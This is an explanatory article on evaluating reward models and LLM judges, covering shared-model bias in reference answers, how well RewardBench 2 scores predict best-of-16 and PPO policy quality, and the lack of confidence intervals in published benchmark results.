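A reward model's test score can be inflated when related models helped produce both its training data and the reference answers. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on step-by-step evaluations written by a large Qwen3.5 model. To test the reward model's individual steps, they had another Qwen3.5 model turn human feedback into reference evaluations. Accuracy on these steps was 65.8% with their method and 54.3% with training on final verdicts alone. Part of that gain could come from habits that the two Qwen models share, such as how they divide a comparison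 into criteria.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Developers choosing a reward model want its benchmark score to predict the quality of the resulting policy. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores do this. To keep the benchmark independent, they took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased user conversations and checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

In one experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. If the 113 models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91, but many of them share training data or a base model. The models also vary widely in quality, and the correlation could be much weaker among the few best.

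The results differed under reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Low benchmark scores did somewhat predict poor results. But reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top scores, and training the reward model on prompts from a different source also worsened results.

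The team reports the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any decline later in training. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a reward model with better uncertainty estimates trains a better policy. Still, it suggests that developers need a reward model closely related to the policy during training and a judge unrelated to that reward model during evaluation.

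### What benchmarks report

Published evaluations rarely report judge uncertainty. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics, so at most 16% reported judge error. The survey covered papers, and live leaderboards may differ. Fiedler says it is common to report raw judge scores without corrections or intervals.

RewardBench 2's main results table reports scores to a tenth of a point without confidence intervals. If each domain score is treated as a share of independent prompts, the leading model's average of 84.1 has a sampling margin of about 2.1 points, compared with its 2.0-point lead over the second model. The margin is about 7 points on precise instruction following, which has only 160 prompts. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt could give a more precise estimate of the gap between them. Neither margin accounts for errors in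 the benchmark's labels, which for factual questions depend on two language models agreeing that an answer is accurate.

Some benchmarks instead report how well the judge agrees with people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts and found agreement of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range among the experts. The paper cites this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark. The check is valuable, but it gives no margin of error for the difference between two models, and Arawjo's results show that a ranking can be false even when agreement is this high.

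According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST now call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce judge error. Fiedler's more specific checklist has evaluators report whether they corrected the score, which models' outputs humans labeled, which sources of randomness the interval covers, and how often the judge was wrong about each model.
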